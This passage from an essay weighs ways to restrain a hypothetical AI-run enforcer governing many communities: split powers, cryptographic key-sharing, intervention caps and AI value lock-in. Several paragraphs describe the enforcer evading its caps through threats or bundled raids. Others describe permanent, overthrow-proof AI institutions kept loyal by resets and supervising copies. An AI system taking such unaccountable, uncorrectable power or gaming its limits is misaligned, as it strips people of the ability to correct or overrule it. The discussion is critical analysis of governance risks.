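Different bodies could control what the enforcer sees, what it concludes and what it does. One might operate the sensors but have no power to punish. A court would decide whether someone had broken a rule, and a third body would control the drones and bank accounts but act only on the court's order. Community courts would decide what local practices meant. In a dispute over shunning, an Amish court might explain what the practice involved and why, and a common court would decide whether the shunning had prevented someone from leaving.

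If the enforcer could not act without a community court's ruling, the court could delay or refuse. This would restore some of the bargaining power that intermediaries lose when a ruler no longer needs them. A cryptographic method called secure multiparty computation could support the arrangement by dividing control of encrypted information among several parties. A recording might then stay locked unless the observing body, the common court and the community court all agreed to open it.

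The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar developed a related proposal called "transformative accommodation". Under her scheme, a religious community might decide who is married while the state divides the property after a divorce. At set points, a member can take her case to the other authority if one has failed her, which gives both a reason to treat her well.

Community courts can become another means of control for local leaders, as the warrant chiefs' courts did in south-eastern Nigeria. A court of elders might see nothing wrong with a beating that an elder had ordered. If the common court can overrule it in such cases, somebody has to decide which cases qualify. The Ottoman cabinet, for example, made the final decision on the powers of the Armenian parish boards.

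Separation also depends on the bodies being independent. Suppose each of three bodies has a one-in-ten chance of approving an abusive order. If their errors are unrelated, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. If they rely on copies of the same AI system, they may make the same mistake, and the chance that all three approve the order could be as high as one in ten. Communities would be better protected if the bodies used systems from different developers and included people with the authority to refuse, although people are slower and can take bribes.

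### A fixed number of interventions

A government with few officers has to choose its cases. The founders of an enforcer could recreate this scarcity by allowing it, say, 50 interventions a year among 1,000 communities. If it detected 20 murders and 4,000 slaps in a year, it could deal with all the murders and 30 of the slaps, so the chance of it acting on any one slap would be less than 1 per cent. Communities would not have to agree on the exact meaning of coercion, because the enforcer would have no interventions to spare for borderline cases.

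In a year with sixty murders, however, the limit would leave ten of them without a response. The founders could exempt murder, but would then have to explain why they had not exempted kidnapping or the rape of a child. Each exemption would be reasonable, and after enough of them the limit would cover only trivial offences.

The enforcer could also get around the limit. It might count a raid on 200 homes as one intervention, or obtain obedience through threats without using any of its allowance. It could spend all fifty interventions on one unpopular monastery unless each community had its own limit. And if everyone knew that it had reached its total in October, a violent leader could act without fear of intervention until January.

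Outsiders could check a limit on the number of interventions more easily than a promise to act only in serious cases, because people could argue for years about what was serious. But whoever set the limit could change it simply by deciding to, so it would still depend on their restraint.

### Whether an AI system could bind itself

Human rulers fail to keep promises partly because they die, lose wars or depend on officers who turn against them. An AI enforcer might have none of these weaknesses. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued chosen goals for at least millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

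Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could question a stored digital mind about situations that nobody imagined when the goals were set, which it could not do with a written text. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect the stored mind from damage. The institution would then have to keep its working AI systems loyal to those goals as the systems learned. It could frequently reset them to a tested version, have less experienced copies supervise them, and put difficult questions to many copies and follow the majority. If it also had unchallenged military and economic power, and loyal AI systems did all its essential work, human rebels could not overthrow it.

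Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could solve commitment problems by jointly designing AI systems that embody a compromise and giving those systems the power to enforce it. A hundred communities could build an enforcer that never looked inside a home unless someone had complained. It would still follow that rule after everyone who negotiated it had died, which no emperor could guarantee.

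They claim that this is possible, not that it is likely. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI systems the intended goals, though they expect that people could solve a simplified version of the problem with enough time and effort. They are more confident that an institution could store such goals than that the goals would stay stable. Communities would also need to confirm that the promised limit was part of the system. Garfinkel observes that software is easier to inspect than a police officer's brain, but a superintelligent system might still be too complex for communities to understand. Even an enforcer that had promised not to look would probably have to watch for people building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

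The same methods would preserve a bad rule as firmly as a good limit. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making and reverence for a particular religion among the goals that could be preserved. Suppose the founders decided that shunning was never coercion, and later generations concluded that it had trapped thousands of people. The resets and supervisors would keep the original definition in force. They would also preserve a definition of coercion so broad that no monastery could accept a lifelong vow. Decius's order lapsed within about two years, but an enforcer of this kind could repeat such an order every year indefinitely. To avoid any change in its values, an institution might even prevent philosophical inquiry that could expose a mistake in them.

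Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People could then correct mistakes, but a majority could also vote to remove the limit that protected a minority. Founders could make it easier to repeal a common rule than to add one, perhaps by requiring half the communities to agree to a repeal and nine-tenths to an addition. This would make communities safer from new rules, but half of them could also abolish the rule that let children find out that there were other places to live.
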